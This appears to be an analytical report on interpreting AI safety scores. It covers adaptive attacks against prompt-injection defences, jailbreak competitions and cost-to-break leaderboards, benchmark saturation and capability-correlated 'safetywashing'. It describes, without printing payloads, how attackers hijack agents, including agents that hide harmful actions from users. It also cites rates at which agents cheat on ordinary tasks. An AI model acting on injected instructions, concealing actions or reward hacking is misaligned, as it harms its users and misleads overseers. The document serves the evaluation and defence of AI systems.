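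Galisai and colleagues argue that models have learned to refuse familiar wording without understanding the harm behind it, which would be overfitting. They may well be right, but they did not compare the models with the same models before safety training. Their experiment does show that a suite of plain requests has narrow coverage. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between plain and disguised requests in Chinese.

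Safety training can carry over to unfamiliar forms of attack, at least in some areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe replies to restated requests about weapons of mass destruction, while GPT-5.4 gave them 24% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 89%. Judging by the percentages, each model received only about 45 such requests, so the two Claude models' true rates could still be as high as 6%, but the gap between them and most of the others is far too large to be chance.

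### Attacks adapted to the defence

All of these prompts were fixed before the test began. An attacker who watches how a defence responds can do much better. CAISI's red teamers raised a hijacking rate from 11% to 81% this way.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter its input or output, and two rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

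For example, MetaSecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded against their retrained model 2% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, another retraining defence, failed in every case. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still let 71% of the attacks through when protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so an automated judge's false alarms can't explain these figures.

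The researchers also attacked undefended models, so their AgentDojo results show what each defence added. The table gives some of these results. The adaptive attacks had up to 800 tries in each of about 80 cases, and the median number of tries excludes cases where the attack never succeeded.

| System | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Legitimate tasks completed |
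|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign, a retrained Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| GPT-5 Mini, undefended | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |

The first two rows provide the before-and-after comparison that most studies lack. Retraining cut the static rate from 35% to 5% but the adaptive rate only from 100% to 96%, which is good evidence that optimisation distorted the static score. Attacks did take more effort after retraining, with the median number of tries rising from 14 to 37. Because the adaptive rate started at 100%, it may also hide some partial progress.

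PIGuard gave more real protection, cutting the success rate of adaptive attacks by 39 points. Most adaptive attacks still succeeded, however, even though only 1% of static attacks did. PIGuard also nearly halved the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed, which would be hard for a bank to accept.

The results for GPT-5 Mini illustrate narrow coverage. The static attack had a 0% success rate both without a defence and with each of the seven that Nasr and colleagues added, so it could not show whether any of them helped. Under adaptive attack, the rate was 75% without a defence. With defences, it ranged from 47% for Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt to help the model keep to the user's task, to 81% for ProtectAI's detector. The six-point rise could easily be noise, but the fall to 47% probably isn't. OpenAI may have trained the model to resist this well-known static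 attack, in which case overfitting also contributed to the 0% rate, but the figures don't show whether that happened.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Few of a bank's real attackers may be this capable. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, rather than how hard it is. When they attacked the filters, their software also had access to the filter's confidence score for each verdict, which a bank's customers can't see. The successful attacks typically took between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the system, so a rule that locks an account after five suspicious uploads would stop most of them. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

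But a suite that sends each attack once does not test the account lock either. An attacker can also do some of his practising on systems other than the bank's. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built layered filters that stopped every ordinary attack on one set of requests. An attack adapted to those filters then succeeded 71% of the time, and one developed without access to them succeeded 33% of the time. Attackers don't need a laboratory's resources, since human competitors with limited information also broke every defence they faced in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

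Testing with a static suite doesn't limit how often an attacker who can try again will succeed. By the rule of three, no escapes in 1,000 tests means that the escape rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for attacks from the same source as the suite. A persistent attacker keeps whatever nearly worked, changes it and tries again, so his attacks aren't a random sample from that source. If he finds one wording that works reliably, he can use it on every customer.

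Even well-known attacks can succeed against a model with a measured escape rate of 0%. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to four small open models. All four had an escape rate of 0% when only each model's most likely reply was counted. They then combined each request with 18 known jailbreak templates and sampled 100 replies to every combination. Against three of the models, all 100 requests succeeded at least once.

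Kapoor and colleagues also estimated the probability of a harmful reply under the most effective template, which was between 78% and 91% for these three models. An automated judge is bound to wrongly flag some replies when it grades 1,800 per request, but occasional errors can't explain rates that high. The models that scored zero differed even without a template. The estimated probability of a harmful reply to the plain requests was 0.4% for two of them and 21% for another.

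Adaptive attacks can prove that a system has a weakness, but their failure may only mean that the testers gave up too soon or lacked skill. Nasr and colleagues therefore consider surviving such attacks necessary but never sufficient for a claim of robustness, and they warn developers against optimising for the particular attacks in the paper.

Their results also don't cover defences in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. They left these out because, in most of their scenarios, no wording of the attack could have succeeded against these defences. Such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

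## Public competitions, leaderboards and safety indices

Few companies choosing a model for a product can afford to hire hundreds of attackers. Public competitions recruit them, and several organisations now attack new models soon after release and publish the scores. Both kinds of results are independent of developers' reports of their own tests, but they come in different units, such as a share of attempts, a grade or a sum of money.

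### A hijacking competition with 464 entrants

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people tried to hijack AI agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran the competition over three weeks with several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models succeeded.

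Each of the 41 scenarios places an agent partway through a task, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and leaves one gap for the attacker's text in the data the agent reads. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would usually have to guess both.

Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. The final figures cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a trial round. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13, so the 0.5% is an average over 13 scenarios with known weaknesses and 24 in which nobody found one.

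Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Some models were more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use, and Claude Opus 4.5's were 1.1% and 0.6%. Three of the models can't process images, so they weren't tested on computer use and their overall rates exclude it.

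The scoring rule lowered all these rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but hid it in only about half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published shares imply a harmful action in about 2% of attempts, hidden in roughly a quarter of them. On harmful actions alone, Gemini was therefore about eight times as vulnerable as Opus, rather than 17 times. A bank would care more about the harmful actions, because telling customers that their money is gone does little to help them.

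### Where the attempts went

The Arena's rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, and participants chose which scenarios to attack. If they had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro only in computer-use scenarios, its overall rate would have been about 16% instead of 8.5%, with no change to the model.

Attack success rates also depend on what participants do after they find an attack that works. Someone who fails 99 times, succeeds once and stops has a success rate of 1%. If he then sends 100 slightly altered copies of the attack and they all work, his rate rises to 50.5%. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but that would not catch altered copies. They suspect that participants reused attacks in this way, because successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, started to climb faster partway through the competition.

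The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% if all attempts are counted and 12.8% if only submissions are counted.

The models' ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the order stayed largely stable throughout. The organisers also hid the models' names and gave each participant a randomly chosen default model, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the sponsors' influence. However, the paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not of Google, whose model came last.

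After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested all the models on the same collection of 2,679 successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with attacks succeeding 2.5% of the time. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, did better than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%), both of which had ranked above it in the competition. The rerun corrects for uneven effort across models but introduces a bias, because most of the collection came from attacks on the weaker models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, while the 44 taken from Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

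The competition's success rates understate the risk from a criminal who has already found a working attack. They average over all the failures that came before a success, while the criminal can keep using the attack that worked. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because participants knew more than real attackers would, but this doesn't account for reuse. Attacks that had broken the Claude and GPT models worked on the same model again at least half the time. For someone who already has such an attack, the chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.5 is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

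CAISI, which helped with the analysis, considers competitions particularly useful for testing models that already resist known static attacks. The Arena's results support this view, since a few people found weaknesses that a fixed list could easily miss. One participant contributed a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

### Grades relative to a reference system

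MLCommons, an industry association, grades chat systems with a benchmark called AILuminate. It uses 12,000 private prompts to give each system an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 hazards. Another 12,000 prompts are public, for practice. The top grade has a fixed threshold, while the others depend on how often the system breaks the rules compared with a reference system. The percentages below are the grade boundaries that MLCommons shows for its jailbreak test.

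| Grade | Violating responses, relative to the reference system | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---:|
| Excellent | Fixed goal | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | More than one and a half times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Above 46.3% |

The boundaries imply that the reference system gave violating responses about 15% of the time. "Good" therefore means about as safe as that system, which is less safe than most buyers would expect from the word. The bands are also wide enough that a system's violation rate could rise from 8% to 23% without lowering its grade.

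Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, use the same scale to measure how safely systems respond under attack. They send a system a set of harmful prompts, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The "Resilience Gap" is the share of safe responses in the first round minus the share in the second.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports a trial of 39 systems in which 35 got a lower grade under attack. Of these, 29 fell by one grade and six fell by two. Five of the six went from Good to Poor, so their share of violating responses must have risen by more than 23 percentage points. A one-grade fall is much harder to interpret, because it could reflect an increase of anything from a fraction of a point to more than 38 points. Three systems had a Very Good grade before the attacks, and none did afterwards.

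Reports of the gap between violation rates with and without a jailbreak should also give both rates. A system that gives violating responses to 60% of prompts in either case has a gap of zero, and so appears perfectly resilient.

Goel and colleagues intended the trial to test the method and planned a full version for early 2026. They took the prompts from the public practice set and used only widely known attacks, so developers could have trained on both. MLCommons tested only open-weight models and withheld their names. The trial is good evidence that ordinary safety grades overstate resistance to jailbreaks, but a buyer can't use it to choose a model.

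### The cost of finding a reliable jailbreak

An escape rate doesn't measure how much work an attacker has to do. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, estimates that work in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations of these techniques at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500.

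They tested the combinations on harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it if fewer than four succeeded, then repeated the check with 24 other requests. The first check loses little accuracy, since a combination with a true success rate of 75% has only about a 3% chance of failing it.

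The results from July 2026 fall into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Cost to break has advantages over an escape rate. It accounts for repeated attempts, and it reflects that a safeguard helps the defender by making attacks more expensive. The 75% rule also excludes one-off lucky successes, because an attacker needs a method they can reuse.

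The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking. If nothing works in 1,000 random tries, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.3%, which is at least 21 times lower than Grok 4.5's 6.3%. But $14,000 is about 240 times $58, so the rest of the difference must come from other parts of the cost estimate, such as the price of each try. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost in other ways, which changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

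The cost also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. About 1 in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with 3 in 4 of the combinations the red teamer chose. An attacker with similar experience would usually need only one or two tries. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore warns that its cost figures are based on a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices.

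With a 75% threshold, the leaderboard would list no universal jailbreaks even if hundreds of combinations each worked on 70% of requests. The automated judge's errors make the threshold stricter in practice. Checked against 600 human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those error rates applied to every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to be scored at 75%. The number of combinations that passed suggests that the judge misses fewer successes when an attack is strong, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are still more likely to be too low than too high.

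The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply only to static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they are expensive to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, about which the leaderboard provides the least information. They present their standard as a minimum, so a model that passes isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails lacks defences its competitors already use.

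### Separate benchmarks and a combined index

Gray Swan publishes its own tests of models without merging them into one score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. In early December 2026, its newest reports included these results, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
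| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. The third gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task with no attacker involved. An average of the three would have no clear meaning, so it makes sense to keep them separate.

Measuring success per attempt makes the gap between models look larger than it is for a persistent attacker. On chemical misuse, the attack success rate against Gemini 4 Neon is about four times the rate against GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time against Gemini and 51% against Astra, a ratio of less than two. These figures are rough because attempts are not independent.

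Publishing separate scores doesn't stop other people from singling one out. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), both news reports on the tracker, put reward hacking in the headline. The reward hacking benchmark uses 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports results from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results have little bearing on whether a stranger can hijack a bank's assistant.

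The tracker also publishes results from Gray Swan's ongoing competitions. In the November 2026 round, the break rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan now counts each message from a participant as an attempt, whereas the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena counted each chat. Under the newer rule, an attack that succeeds on the tenth message counts as one success in ten attempts.

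Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a single Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common jailbreak techniques. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

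A weighted mean can give the same score to very different models. Suppose the refusal rate on harmful requests counts twice as much as the answer rate on harmless ones. A model with rates of 98% and 80% and another with rates of 90% and 96% both score 92, although the second answers five times as many harmful requests and the first refuses five times as many harmless ones. A buyer would need to see the two rates separately to choose between the models.

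Artificial Analysis restricted the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This avoids many disputes about what counts as a failure, such as those that affected the privacy and impersonation results in Contreras's test. It also excludes subjects on which customers may most need guidance, including bias, manipulation and data privacy. Artificial Analysis plans to cover malicious tool calls in a later version.

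### Agreement and disagreement between sources

The sources agree on some models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and more for Grok 4.5 than for any other model in its July comparison. A few weeks later, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, reported that Claude Fable 5 had entered F5's own leaderboard at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Because the two organisations used different tests, the large difference they both found is most likely due to the models themselves.

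GPT-5.4 is a much less tidy case:

| Source | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Cisco, single-turn attacks | 2.7% succeeded |
| Cisco, multi-turn attacks | 24.7% succeeded |
| 0DIN | 36% succeeded, the worst result on its list |
| F5 | Security score of 93.2, fourth best |

0DIN's *LLM rankings* come from a bug-bounty programme, which pays researchers for weaknesses they find in AI models. The probes are exploits that researchers have already confirmed, so a high success rate is expected. This effect can be large. In the Arena, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5% over all attempts and 45% for attacks that had already worked on some model. Conley and Chang measured the two Cisco rates, which differ ninefold even though one company did all the testing.

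Selection explains 0DIN's high percentage but not why GPT-5.4 comes last. The models on the list have not all faced the same number of probes, which could be part of the reason but can't account for the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 failed 492 of 1,385 probes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 309 of 1,683, or 18%. Even if GPT-5.4 had resisted another 298 probes, its failure rate would be 29%. A more likely reason is that GPT-5.4 is vulnerable to particular exploits that 0DIN has and F5 uses less or not at all.

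The ranks on F5's list also depend on very small differences. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* give Grok 4.7 High, in third place, 93.3 and GPT-5.4, in fourth, 93.2. An earlier Grok model entered at the bottom in August, so a buyer can't safely judge a model by its developer's earlier results.

The type of test can change how two current models compare. On Gray Swan's tracker, Gemini 4 Neon's rates for chemical and biological misuse are two to four times GPT-6.2 Astra's. On the leaderboard for FORTRESS, the suite by Knight and colleagues, their risk scores are close, at 14.2 and 13.4. Gray Swan counts successful jailbreaks, some of them multi-turn, whereas FORTRESS scores replies to single prompts on a wider range of subjects. The two models may well respond similarly to a plain dangerous question but differ when someone makes a sustained effort to jailbreak them.

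Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they share material or interests. Artificial Analysis includes a version of FORTRESS in its index, so a model that does well on one is more likely to do well on the other. Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale AI, which produces FORTRESS, also supported the risk classification that Artificial Analysis published with the index. Cisco and F5 both sell AI security products, so they benefit from worrying figures.

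### Defences against gaming

All these organisations know that developers will try to improve a published score, and they protect their tests in different ways. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, and MLCommons holds back half of its prompts. Secrecy keeps a test from entering training data through the web, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests are harmful and the verdicts correct. Chouldechova and colleagues found faults in a public collection by making such checks. Developers can still see secret prompts when a closed model is tested, because the tester has to send every prompt to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to learn from them. The Safety Index is more exposed, because four of its five evaluations are public.

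New attacks protect a test better than secret ones, because a developer can't train on attacks that nobody has written yet. Dziemian and colleagues aim to update the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models. They also give each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. This helps developers fix their models, but it makes the attacks unreliable as a test, because a later Claude model that resisted them might be safer in general or might only have learned those examples. FAR.AI likewise shared an unredacted report with the companies before publication.

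Renewing a competition makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Scores ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% in the Arena and from 0.3% to 11.4% in Gray Swan's November competition. The two had different participants, models, tasks and counting rules, so these ranges can't show whether agents have become easier or harder to break.

Of the four indices, only the Safety Index penalises refusals of harmless requests in its headline figure. AILuminate bases its grades on the share of responses that break no rule, so a system that refused everything would get a grade of Excellent. The same system would have no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Even the Safety Index can test only harmless requests that resemble the harms it covers, so a model could pass while refusing many ordinary questions about debt or medicine.

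### What the public figures leave out

| Source | Headline figure | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Successes per attempt | Attacks over several turns, defences outside the model |
| AILuminate | Grade relative to a reference system | Longer conversations, agents, over-refusal |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | A separate percentage for each benchmark | Repeated attempts, in its one-attempt misuse scores |
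| AI Security Leaderboard | Cost to find a universal jailbreak | Adaptive attacks, agents, open-weight models, over-refusal |
| Safety Index | Weighted mean of correct refusals and answers | Hijacking, privacy, bias, manipulation |

The leaderboard leaves out open-weight models, so it probably omits the model that is easiest to misuse. This matters for FAR.AI's larger argument that an attacker turned away by one model will move on to a weaker one. In May 2026, FAR.AI separately tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% in every field, and a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

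Artificial Analysis includes open-weight models but runs them without separate safety filters, as an attacker would. It tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever filters those have. This is a fair way to compare the risk of misuse. It is less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own guardrail, because the guardrail could make the company's product much safer than the model as tested.

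For a customer, the most important omission from public scores is its own application. No public score covers the bank's system prompt, help pages, payment tools or the check between the model and a transfer. AILuminate, the AI Security Leaderboard and the Safety Index provide no evidence on hijacking, the bank's worst category. The Arena and the tracker's separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection are more relevant, but they use Gray Swan's scenarios rather than the bank's.

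Some commercial tests more closely resemble the way real products are used. PromptArmor, a company that sells AI risk management, makes *FrontierBreach*, which puts hijacking attacks into long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, a customer who relied on other benchmarks would have seen only attack success rates of zero for that model, and might have concluded that it could safely read outsiders' documents.

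The bank can still use public results to make a shortlist. It could reject any model that FAR.AI can break for $58 and look up the hijacking results for the rest. It could then run its own 1,000 attacks against each remaining model inside the finished assistant, preferably with many more than 20 on hijacking.

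## How safety scores have changed across model generations

Companies that run LLM applications replace the underlying model several times, and each new model often has better safety scores than the last. The new model may be safer, but scores can also rise because the tests have become too easy, the developer reports different tests, or the model has become better at recognising a test. The trend alone does not identify the cause, because developers change the training data, the safety training, the model's abilities and often the tests at the same time. Identifying the cause requires an experiment that changes one of these and keeps the rest fixed.

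### Suites near their ceiling

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues launched *HELM Safety*, a public leaderboard at Stanford University, in November 2024. It combines five older benchmarks. Besides HarmBench and XSTest, these are BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions to look for social bias; SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 bluntly harmful requests; and Anthropic Red Team, a collection of attacks that people wrote against earlier models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) records how six models stood on 3 November 2025:

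| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
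| **Average** | **0.98** | **0.97** | **0.91** | **0.91** | **0.87** | **0.84** |

Every model scored at least 0.92 on the first four benchmarks. HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5's and Grok-4's averages. Without HarmBench, all six averages would lie between 0.95 and 0.98.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the models people want to compare. On SimpleSafetyTests, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about one request. XSTest has 450 prompts, so a score of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and most of the differences in that row could be due to chance. Like the Safety Index, the XSTest score combines two kinds of error. A score of 0.96 means about 18 mistakes, which could all be refusals of safe prompts (an over-refusal rate of 7%) or all be answers to unsafe ones (an escape rate of 9%).

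The next version of the leaderboard covers 81 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks that benchmark as saturated there, and the lab says the same of *SimpleSafetyTests*, *BBQ*, *Anthropic Red Team* and HarmBench. HarmBench can be saturated despite Grok-4's score of 0.40 because saturation depends on which models are compared. Ulurmak and Kurban treat it as a narrowing of the gaps between the best systems, which can happen while weaker ones still do badly. HELM also uses an easy form of HarmBench, sending each harmful request directly, whereas Mazeika and colleagues wrapped the requests in attacks.

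Much of this progress is probably real, since leading models now refuse nearly all blunt requests for help with a crime and many older ones did not. But a score near 1 is not evidence of how a model handles anything harder. On the same day in November 2025, scores on a second Stanford suite still ranged from 0.40 to 0.93, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.87 on HELM Safety but scored 0.48 on the second suite.

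Replacing old benchmarks with new ones reduces saturation only modestly. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 were highly saturated, including 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

### What developers report in 2026

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card that describes how they tested it. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls its older standard safety tests "relatively saturated" and drops two prompt injection tests for the same reason. In their place, it reports results on difficult conversations from real use, fixed jailbreaks, and attackers that adapt over several turns. For the adaptive attackers, it reports the worst result across a stated number of attempts, so the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

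These tests are harder and closer to a realistic threat model, but they favour the newest model through the same drafting bias that FORTRESS tried to limit. OpenAI built the difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its attackers developed the fixed jailbreaks against past GPT models. Suppose two models each fail 5% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a suite made from the first model's failures, the first would fail 100% of the tests and the second about 5%. The effect is smaller in practice because real models share many weaknesses, but OpenAI says it expects older models to do worse on the fixed jailbreaks.

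Half of those jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. That guards against overfitting but not against this bias, because both halves were aimed at older models. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could find out how much of such a gap is real by developing a second set of attacks against Astra and running the old and new sets on both models.

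The share of agent hijacking attacks that OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would still succeed at least once about 19% of the time, down from 98%. But these results may overstate Astra's resistance to other attackers, because OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and this test. The multi-turn jailbreak results are better evidence that the training generalizes, because those attackers were held out and, by OpenAI's account, quite different from the ones used in training.

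Anthropic's system cards show why scores for separate categories are worth publishing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model resists hijacking better than any earlier Claude on an external benchmark, but gives undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model handles conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 does, but handles those about surveillance and influence operations worse.

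*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of three Claude models, found that static disguises had almost stopped working and that most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

Scores in successive cards do not give a reliable trend. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data change, so scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with current ones. It therefore reruns some older models on the current tests. This is the right comparison, although the rerun may use a later version of the old model than the one first released.

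### Scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also rise because models have become generally more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They applied principal component analysis to scores from 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. For chat models, this combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between the capability score and each safety benchmark, using up to 26 chat models.

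In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models got better safety scores.

| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting machine-made jailbreaks | −28% |
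| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks refined by another model | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability or computing power. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains on such benchmarks as progress in safety. Escape rates under jailbreaks did not show this pattern. If anything, more capable models did slightly worse on them, but the correlation of −31% across 26 models has a 95% interval from roughly −60% to +10%.

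On BBQ, the correlation depended on the type of question. It was −37% on questions that lack the information needed to answer them and 77% on questions that supply it, which mostly test reading comprehension. HELM's version of BBQ includes both types and reports a single accuracy figure, so a model with better reading comprehension can appear less biased.

A high correlation doesn't prove that capability produced the safety score, because the companies that can afford the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training. If a model avoids more misconceptions because it knows more, its users still benefit, but Ren and colleagues dispute whether its developer should get credit for safety work. They also argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve.

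The analysis covers models from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed since. Grok-4 was one of the most capable models of 2025 and had the lowest HarmBench score of the six models above, so capability alone does not make a model refuse. Some of the most capable models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5, are also among the hardest to jailbreak. Ulurmak and Kurban still describe the link between capability and resistance to attack as "under-characterized". A developer could test the link directly by training copies of one model with and without a particular safety method and comparing their scores. Outsiders without access to training can compare models of similar capability. Ren and colleagues ask the makers of every new safety benchmark to publish its correlation with capability.

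### Which tests get reported

Developers choose which results to publish. A review by Röttger and colleagues, cited by Kaiyom and colleagues, found that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for published results for 24 well-known models on the five benchmarks in HELM Safety. Only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark had a full and current published result, and 16 of the models had none.

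This is strong evidence of patchy reporting but weak evidence of cherry-picking, because many of the 102 benchmarks may have been too narrow, poor or old to be worth running. Cherry-picking, the harmful kind of selective reporting, means choosing which scores to report after seeing the results. Suppose a developer runs 12 tests on a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. About six scores will go up by chance, and a card that contained only those six would show steady improvement.

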